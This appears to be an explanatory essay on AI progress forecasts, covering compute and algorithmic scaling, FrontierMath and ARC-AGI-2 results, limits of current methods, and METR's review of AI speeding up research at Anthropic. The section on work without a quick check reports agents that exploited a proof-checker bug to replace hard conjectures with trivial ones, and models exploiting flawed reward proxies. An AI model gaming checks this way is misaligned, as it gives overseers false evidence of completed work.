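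Toby Ord expects a slowdown earlier than Nesov does. Nesov focuses on how much compute companies can buy, while Ord doubts how much more capability it will bring them. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and suggests that compute scaling will contribute perhaps half as much to progress as it has since 2020. In February 2026 he still saw room to scale up reinforcement learning tenfold twice more, once to match the size of pretraining and again because companies could afford much larger training runs overall. He accepts that someone may find a new way to turn compute into capability, as happened with reasoning models.

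Redwood Research expects compute scaling to slow around 2029. It expects AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later, in the early 2030s, because developers need time to make full use of the hardware they have.

### Why progress may continue anyway

Computing power would grow a lot before this slowdown. Nesov's 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the figure for Grok 4. If algorithmic efficiency also improved threefold a year from mid-2025 to mid-2028, effective compute would rise about 2,700-fold. If that is enough for superintelligence, the later slowdown won't delay superintelligence.

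Budgets also depend on revenue, which has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Epoch thinks this pace almost certainly can't last. OpenAI presents its growth as a cycle in which compute leads to better models, which bring in revenue for more compute. Ord suspects that revenue mostly drives compute rather than the reverse, so a company that bought ten times as many chips wouldn't earn ten times as much. If he is right, customer demand determines how far the build-out goes, and investors can't sustain it indefinitely by themselves.

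Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" even if spending levels off, since companies would still add chips every year and each generation would be better. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware and a threefold one in algorithms would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, even if investment grew no faster than the economy. This is a strong reply if algorithms keep improving threefold a year when compute growth slows.

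### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much of the improvement in models extra compute can explain and attribute the rest to better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a gain of about threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues report that later work by Ho and others, which combines many benchmarks, gives about sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has suggested a range of 16- to 60-fold.

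These differences compound. Over three years, a threefold annual gain becomes 27-fold, a sixfold gain 216-fold and a 16-fold gain about 4,100-fold. Relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figures are more plausible for followers than for leaders, because followers can train on a stronger model's outputs.

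It is also unclear which improvements have made training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared, at small scale, the effect of replacing GPT-2's design with that of the much newer OLMo-2 and the effect of replacing a 2019 dataset with a 2025 one. Better data accounted for most of the gain in efficiency, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on model design hardly mattered. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer one draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to select text that improves a model. If this kind of work on data drives efficiency gains, a chip shortage might not slow them much, though producing synthetic data also takes compute.

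### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations responsible. They changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The components included the optimiser and the way the model encodes word order. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Together, the changes gave an efficiency gain of less than 10-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for innovations they had not tested, such as better datasets, still left the total under 100-fold at small scale.

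Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the architecture that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers increased training efficiency about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, increased it a further 3.7-fold. Their total for all innovations is 3,360-fold, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

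A slowdown in compute growth can also limit the savings from new methods, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new method needs as much compute as the old one at 10^20 FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A company that trains with 10^23 FLOP needs only an eighth of the compute the old method would require. A company that can't get beyond 10^21 FLOP saves only half, however long it waits.

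Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage of transformers increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Some of the threefold annual gain may be a by-product of rising compute. If so, anything that limits compute, including a treaty cap, would slow algorithmic progress too.

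The evidence has weaknesses. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate far beyond that size. Researchers have put far more effort into tuning transformers than into tuning LSTMs, which could exaggerate the difference. Ho and colleagues had earlier used data on published models to look for changes in how steeply performance improves with scale, and found that these changes contributed very little. The reconstruction also leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the original estimate, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The evidence still gives good reason to doubt that efficiency growth is independent of compute, but the 88% figure is probably too precise.

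*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme form of the dependence, in which

capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25, and better algorithms add nothing until T exceeds 10. A sudden leap in methods, even one that AI researchers produced, would then have to wait for more chips. The paper also suggests another reading of the history. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they knew that compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they might find methods that work better at a fixed scale, and efficiency would slow down much less than the history suggests.

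### How long a thousandfold increase takes

If physical compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor e, a thousandfold rise in effective compute takes

t = ln 1000 / ln(c · e)

years. For scale, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts GPT-4's effective training compute at 100,000 to a million times GPT-2's. A thousandfold rise is therefore at least half of that jump on a logarithmic scale. Nobody knows whether it would be enough for superintelligence.

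| Growth in physical compute | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 3.4 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 5.2 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 8.5 years | 4.6 years | 3.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the recent growth rates of about fivefold a year for compute and threefold for efficiency, the product of the two rises a thousandfold in 2.6 years. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, roughly what better chips provide on a constant budget, the same rise takes 4.6 years. If efficiency growth also falls to 1.5-fold, it takes 8.5 years. The drop in efficiency growth adds almost four years when compute is growing 1.5-fold a year, but less than one year when compute is growing fivefold.

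The most important assumption is therefore whether algorithms keep improving after compute growth slows. The end of the build-out would add about two years to each thousandfold step if they do, and about six if they don't. Published estimates also differ much more for efficiency growth than for compute growth, and if efficiency grew 16-fold a year, even a severe chip shortage would hardly matter.

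Scale-dependent methods are only one reason the two rates may fall together. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and a company whose investors lose patience will probably hire fewer researchers as well as buy fewer chips. But scarce compute also gives everyone a stronger incentive to use less of it, and AI systems may take over enough of the research to keep producing new ideas.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

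Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a forecast. Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon Y depends on effective compute, so that Y = F(A · C), where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that developers use for experiments. Because the constant β is positive, each further proportional gain is harder to find, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. In the long run, the growth rate of A is proportional to that of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, and F is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of total research compute.

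METR's time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Under this model, if compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time would rise to 14 months. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would be about two years.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower rate would then continue. Under these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80% success rate seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slower period.

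To check the model, they compared large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Within each family the methods are nearly the same, so differences in time horizon should mainly reflect compute. The relationship was close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude, but it levelled off somewhat at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two. But two families are a small sample, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

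The model assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress and that more labour from human or AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute. When Whitfill and colleagues included a growing number of human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. They say the forecast would no longer apply if AI systems began to drive progress through software alone. They estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, but the confidence interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold, which is too wide to settle the dispute over the rate.

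The 2026 results are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio between the two growth rates. At a seven-month doubling time, going from GPT-5's three hours to a 40-hour working week would have taken until about October 2027. If the second-hand report about GPT-6 Astra is right, it took about a year less. OpenAI's compute doesn't seem to have grown any faster than before, so something else must have sped up progress. The cause may be better algorithms or the early expansion of reinforcement learning, which took little compute but can't be repeated.

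## FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and the abilities current methods may lack

More compute and steadily better algorithms may not be enough to reach superintelligence if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Two tests from 2025 are relevant because their makers designed them to be hard for the methods of the time. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles.

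### FrontierMath Tier 4

By late 2024 the best models scored above 90% on the usual mathematics tests. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a much harder one. Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians wrote hundreds of unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. A program can check each answer, which might be a huge integer or a symbolic expression, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The leading models solved under 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, thought that in the near term anyone without a real expert would need something like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software to solve them.

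Reasoning models soon did better, so Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdocs spent weeks on small research projects and condensed each result into one problem. Participants told Research in Poland (2025) that no mathematician could solve all 50 problems. Epoch's website suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

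The table combines 量子位's figures with those in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

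The change of problem set exaggerates the jump in the middle. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in June 2026 and removed 7 more. Before then, a model could have solved one of those 19 problems and received no credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had also given models ten times as many tokens from November 2025. But the models available at launch had solved only three problems between them. Even if they had also solved all 19 faulty problems, they would have solved fewer than half of the original 50.

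OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld, though the difference isn't statistically significant. Anthropic had no such access, and its Fable 5 still reached 90.2%.

The result refutes the forecast that it would take decades and the idea that language models can't carry out long, expert mathematical reasoning. It is weaker evidence about whether they can do original research, because an expert had already solved every problem and the model only had to supply the final answer. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem a model solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

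### ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, scores on the original 2019 puzzles rose very little while base models grew 50,000-fold. Scores jumped only in late 2024, when developers began to adapt models to each puzzle at test time.

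ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the slogan "Scale is Not Enough". The benchmark left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve and added others in which, for example, a symbol stands for something or the rule to apply depends on context. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% and the average person scored 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025).

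Most of the successful systems used what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a refinement loop, in which the system proposes a rule, tests it on the example pairs and revises it until it fits. The winners of the 2025 competition trained a small model on about 103,000 synthetic puzzles, then trained it further on each test puzzle. They reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq built a refinement harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. By March 2026, the best result in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, was 72.9% at $38.90 per puzzle, from a system that combined several models.

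Larger base models alone were not enough to solve ARC-AGI-2, but scores rose from 3% to well above the average person's in about a year, using systems still built on language models. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, and his colleagues think that engineering can close the remaining gap in accuracy, but that matching people's efficiency still requires new ideas. Chollet regards solving the puzzles as necessary for AGI but not sufficient, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports. On his view, high scores remove one reason to think AGI has not arrived, but they do not show that it has.

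Chollet and colleagues also propose two conditions for today's reasoning systems to automate a task without new science. The pretraining data must cover the relevant knowledge, and the task must provide feedback that a program can verify. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 meet both. Most of the abilities that sceptics consider missing involve work that fails at least one.

### Learning from few examples

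A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. LeCun attributes this kind of inefficiency to what models learn to predict. A language model predicts raw data piece by piece, including details that don't matter. His alternative, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract state and predicts that state instead of the raw data. In principle, a system that models only the important causes and effects should need less experience. Transformer reports that a robot using one version moved objects it had never seen, but so far such systems handle only fairly short, specific tasks.

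Language models can already learn some things from very few examples. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle provides about three examples. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra described unfamiliar games as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. This looks like the kind of world model that LeCun's supporters expect language models to lack.

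Other evidence on world models is mixed. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board. Another group trained models that gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York, but the models' internal maps contained impossible routes.

A model that knows a great deal can pick up a new rule quickly, but it needs far more data than a person does to acquire that background knowledge. This limitation may not be fundamental. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, learns each puzzle from scratch in about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

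### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so what it learns at work survives only in its context window or in notes, whereas a new employee remembers mistakes and improves over months. Training the model further on its experience can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which changes that suit the new data damage older skills. A longer context window can hold more of that experience, but it requires much more computation. In a standard transformer, every token attends to every earlier one, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computation for that step.

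Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods, which produce models with fixed parameters, won't reach AGI without additions such as continual learning. But they expect continual learning to evolve from those methods, because large research groups are already working on it with frontier models. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. Candidates for extending current models include designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and external stores of information that a model can search and update.

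Both kinds of learning already work on a small scale. In 2026, PRO-LONG's searchable log helped GPT-5.6 improve over successive games of NetHack without any change to the model's parameters. The system that won the 2025 ARC competition changed its parameters for each puzzle. Neither result shows a model improving at a varied job for a year while keeping its other skills, which is what employers would want.

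Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, doubts in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI researchers in an isolated data centre could perfect continual learning. Reed argues that they would need a wide range of real problems to judge which learning algorithm was better. This is a reasonable objection for an isolated data centre, but the leading companies have millions of users who bring them problems every day.

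### Forming new concepts

The DeepMind report describes an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis of co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because this requires an agent that experiences physical reality and connects it to symbols. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

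They are probably right, but the example is weaker evidence than it seems. A person who only read pre-Newtonian books would probably fail too. Physicists needed telescopes, experiments and centuries of each other's work, so a fair comparison would give the model instruments and time. The barrier might then be slow experiments rather than an inability to form concepts.

Mathematics is a better place to look for new concepts, since a mathematician can invent one without a laboratory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that, as of July, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that building new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step. Larger claims have followed. Genewein and colleagues mention one, a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Specialists would have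 to study such a proof to judge whether it contains new theory.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system could spend $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Astra solved two problems, and the other systems solved none. The low scores may reflect a lack of new concepts, or just the ordinary difficulty of problems that people hadn't solved either.

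Outside mathematics, novelty is even harder to establish. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, thinks a language model can only recombine what it has stored, and his company, Unreasonable Labs, combines such models with symbolic reasoning. In a demonstration, its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer got a similar proposal from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had already been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

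### Work without a quick check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. When no program can check whether work is good, developers have to use a substitute, such as a person's rating or another model's judgment, and a model under strong pressure to score well may exploit the substitute's flaws. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They describe a group of agents that was trying to prove hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, although some agents protested and eventually staged a boycott.

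Even in coding, work that passes an automatic test can still be poor. Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Mathematics shows a similar gap. In October 2026, the research project First Proof (2026) had 30 experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems. Astra got seven right, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, got nine right and cited adequately in seven, but cost $1,888 in total, compared with $36 for Astra. A third of ProofCouncil's answers still received negative average scores, and the experts found the exposition generally weak. But the frontier models cited the literature much better than before, so the lack of an automatic check slows progress without stopping it.

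Reed's main argument is that models lack practice at most kinds of work. Mathematics and code are exceptions because they offer almost unlimited practice with immediate feedback, and much of the text about code is itself code. For most other work, the training data contain descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. A model can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion and still play badly, because it has learned to produce good-sounding advice instead of winning moves. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Companies can't simulate much of the missing data, since nobody knows how customers or voters will respond to something new until they respond.

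Slow feedback creates a minimum delay. If an AI needs n successive rounds of trial and correction, and each result takes a time τ to arrive, then learning takes at least

t = n · τ

If n is 20 and each result arrives in ten minutes, as it might for a program, the rounds take a little over three hours. If each result takes six months, they take ten years. Running a thousand copies provides more data in each round but doesn't make the results arrive sooner. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a similar point in News India Times about cancer research, which depends on experiments in living bodies that take years to respond. A more intelligent researcher can choose better experiments but can't make the body respond sooner.

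### Whether better learning would remove the limit

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects AI to overcome the shortage of data quickly. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that human learning proves much more efficient learning is possible. An AI that had automated its own research and could then quickly pick up law or drug discovery in digital environments would probably have found an efficient general way to learn. That method would carry over to new fields even if its specific skills didn't, and a small amount of human data might be enough to confirm that it worked.

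In the formula, Davidson's better learner has a smaller n. If it needed two rounds instead of 20, ten years would shrink to one. It could not reduce τ, so it would still have to wait in fields with very slow experiments. Reed objects that efficiency doesn't help where the relevant data don't exist. He also doubts that skills transfer well. Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI companies, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single failure in a frontier model. If training on one task reliably improved performance on others, companies would have less reason to pay for this. But they may just find it quicker than waiting for a better method.

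Reed makes a good case that a model isolated in a data centre won't become expert at everything, but his argument is much weaker as a case for a long delay. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and each customer who gives an agent real work can supply more. Reed thinks collecting the missing data would lengthen the transition by several years, and he says the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years. He also makes an exception for coding, so even if he is right, systems could far exceed people at writing software well before they can run a company.

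### Real barriers and untried problems

When AI models haven't solved a problem, current methods may be unable to solve it, or nobody may have made a serious attempt. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had produced new results on ten open mathematics problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens at the prices of OpenAI's previous model. One result was the existence of "non-sofic" groups, a central open question in group theory. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by thezvi, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. The problem had been within reach of existing models, but nobody had asked them in the right way. Knowing that a solution exists may have helped, because it tells people which problems are worth the effort.

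OpenAI also tried and failed to solve other major problems, but announcements rarely include the number of failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They avoid this problem by using a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget. Running the same list again with ten times the budget would show whether the unsolved problems only require more money.

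Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. Each new run solved fewer new problems, and the share solved at least once seemed likely to level off below 50%. Adding every other model's runs raised that share to 57%, and Epoch guessed that no number of further runs would take it past 70%. A levelling curve like this is decent evidence that a model has reached its limit but poor evidence about the next model, as large gains on the harder Tier 4 problems showed within a year or so.

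The most convincing sign of a real barrier is that scores stay flat across several generations of models, despite serious effort and much more compute. The original ARC-AGI puzzles met that standard for about five years. Making base models larger was not enough, and the puzzles required a new method. Once researchers had test-time adaptation and reasoning models, they overcame the barrier within months. Nobody could have predicted when that would happen from the flat scores of 2023. The open Erdős problems are too new as a test to provide much evidence yet, and learning on the job has no comparable public record.

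### How long the wait for an idea could be

A simple model shows how little protection a missing idea provides. Suppose researchers have the same chance h of finding it in each year. The probability that they have found it after t years is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If h is 7%, the median wait is about ten years, but the chance of success within five years is 30%. The difficulty argument depends on a lower bound for the delay, and someone who wanted to be 90% sure could count on only a year and a half. Hassabis's estimate of a roughly 50% chance that any big idea is missing would make even that delay less certain.

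The argument is stronger if superintelligence needs several ideas in sequence. If it needs two, each as hard to find as before, and researchers can't look for the second until they have the first, then the delay we can be 90% sure of rises to about seven years. Someone who believes that many ideas must be found in sequence can therefore defend a long delay, but would have to explain why researchers couldn't look for them in parallel.

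The chance h isn't fixed either. Genewein and colleagues think that true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast and would probably come in response to current methods reaching a ceiling. A visible stall would draw money and talent into the search for new methods, and some of both has already moved there. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, raised a similar sum in April 2026 for systems that learn from experience without imitating human data. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. AI systems may also help with the search, although Reed expects even a very good automated researcher to be relatively weak at inventing new paradigms.

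## Anthropic in 2026: whether AI is speeding up AI research

Estimates of how long the remaining obstacles will take to overcome usually assume that people do most of the research. If AI systems do it instead, work that would take people ten years could be finished sooner. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), each AI system builds a better successor with little or no human help. Anthropic is the best-documented example so far of AI's effect on the pace of research, because in 2026 it let outsiders examine its internal data on the subject.

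### What METR could see

The outsiders came from METR, the group that produced the time horizon measurements. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks working at the company. The team interviewed some 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

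METR took no payment except free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

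Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That reason makes most sense if much of the speed-up comes from methods that rivals could copy, in which case they may soon accelerate too.

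### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two indices draw on different benchmarks, so their values aren't directly comparable. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

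The result depends on which models the calculation includes. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it also covers newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. When METR added other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

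The unreleased models also help explain why outsiders had seen so little of this. Epoch's public index has risen at a fairly steady pace since late 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and no other change of pace.

A jump and a steeper slope lead to different forecasts. A jump could come from model size, since Mythos belongs to a class of larger models than Claude Opus, Anthropic's previous top line, and a company can't move to a larger class every few months. A steeper slope suggests a lasting cause of faster progress. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. On that reading, progress is still accelerating, but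 some of METR's factor of 1.9 comes from a jump that is already over. There are too few models since October 2025 to tell which reading is right.

METR lists further reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. But some of the growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has at times understated the growth of AI's effects in the real world.

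### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's growing compute contributed to progress in both periods, but it didn't start growing faster. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

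Part of the case that AI is speeding up AI research rests on ruling out other explanations. A hiring spree, a batch of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that none of them explains why it has lasted. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since several ordinary breakthroughs in a row could also keep progress fast for a year. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted, so outsiders can't check how well METR ruled out such a run of breakthroughs.

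The AI systems mostly help people rather than replace them. According to METR, they can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest the systems soon might.

According to Anthropic's automation index, published in September, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also counts work as led by Claude even when people supervise it, so Claude can lead a quarter of the work without being able to do the most important parts alone.

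The index can't explain a doubling by itself either. Suppose that the work Claude leads used to take up 26% of research time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would still have to come from Claude's help with work that people lead. The timing points the same way, because progress had begun to accelerate months before Claude led even 1% of the work.

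### From twelvefold productivity to twofold progress

Anthropic's staff report far larger productivity gains than METR found. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. By October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also includes a count of code.

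| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls on productivity | October 2026 | about 12-fold |
| Lines of code per engineer per day | second quarter of 2026 | 8-fold |
| Median staff estimate of output, in a survey | March 2026 | 4-fold |
| Pace of capability progress (METR) | October 2026 | about 2-fold |

None of the first three is a good measure of research speed. METR calls the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little thought, and Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a useful test of the claim that AI made staff four times as productive. If it did, Anthropic should be equally happy to give up AI assistance and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while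 thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

A METR survey from earlier in the year gives another reason for doubt. Technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed. METR (2026) suspects that this is because they had in mind past studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

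Even if the staff were right, twelvefold productivity and twofold progress would be compatible. Suppose AI makes a share f of research work go S times as fast and leaves the rest alone. Research as a whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

With S at 12, a twofold speed-up requires f to be about 55%. If AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to 2.2-fold. A much larger speed-up would require AI to help with the other 45%, which might include choosing what to study and waiting for a training run to finish.

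This formula somewhat underestimates the speedup, because people reorganise their work around tasks that have become faster. A forum discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, includes the example of engineers who used to spend half their time coding and need a fixed amount of other work for each piece of code. They could at most double their code output, however quickly AI wrote the code. Anthropic's engineers increased theirs eightfold, so either they now do much less other work for each line or much of the extra code is of little use.

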